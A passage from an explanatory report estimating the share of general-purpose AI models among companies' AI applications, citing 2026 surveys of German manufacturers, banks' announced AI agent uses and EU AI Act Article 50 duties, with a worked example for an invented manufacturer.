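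The evidence is weaker for a manufacturer. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, a survey of about 1,500 German companies in March and April 2026, found that 65% of manufacturers with 100 or more employees gave their staff generative AI tools. ZEW counted companies, not applications, so the match with the invented company's 65% is a coincidence. Most companies relied on commercial licences, and tools enriched with a company's own data were still relatively uncommon. A manufacturer that has bought two assistants and trained 70 narrow models has a general-purpose share of about 3% by number of applications, even if every employee uses the assistants daily. Many real manufacturers may therefore have a share well below 65%.

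The share is likely to rise. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), which tracks announcements by 50 banks, classed 31% of the new AI uses in the first quarter of 2026 as agents, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Most current agents run on general-purpose models. Banks are more likely to announce fashionable uses, so these figures are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

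Old applications will slow the rise. To get from 65% to 80% only by adding applications on general-purpose models, the invented manufacturer would need 150 new ones, because (130 + 150) / (200 + 150) = 80%. Replacing old models is faster, since switching 30 of its narrow applications to a general-purpose model would bring it to 80% without adding any.

Article 50 duties will probably spread too. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that growing use of general-purpose models was making these duties more prominent among German startups. In the British survey, 16% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions already used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% did so or planned to within a year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for sensitive steps such as making payments, trading or approving outcomes for customers.
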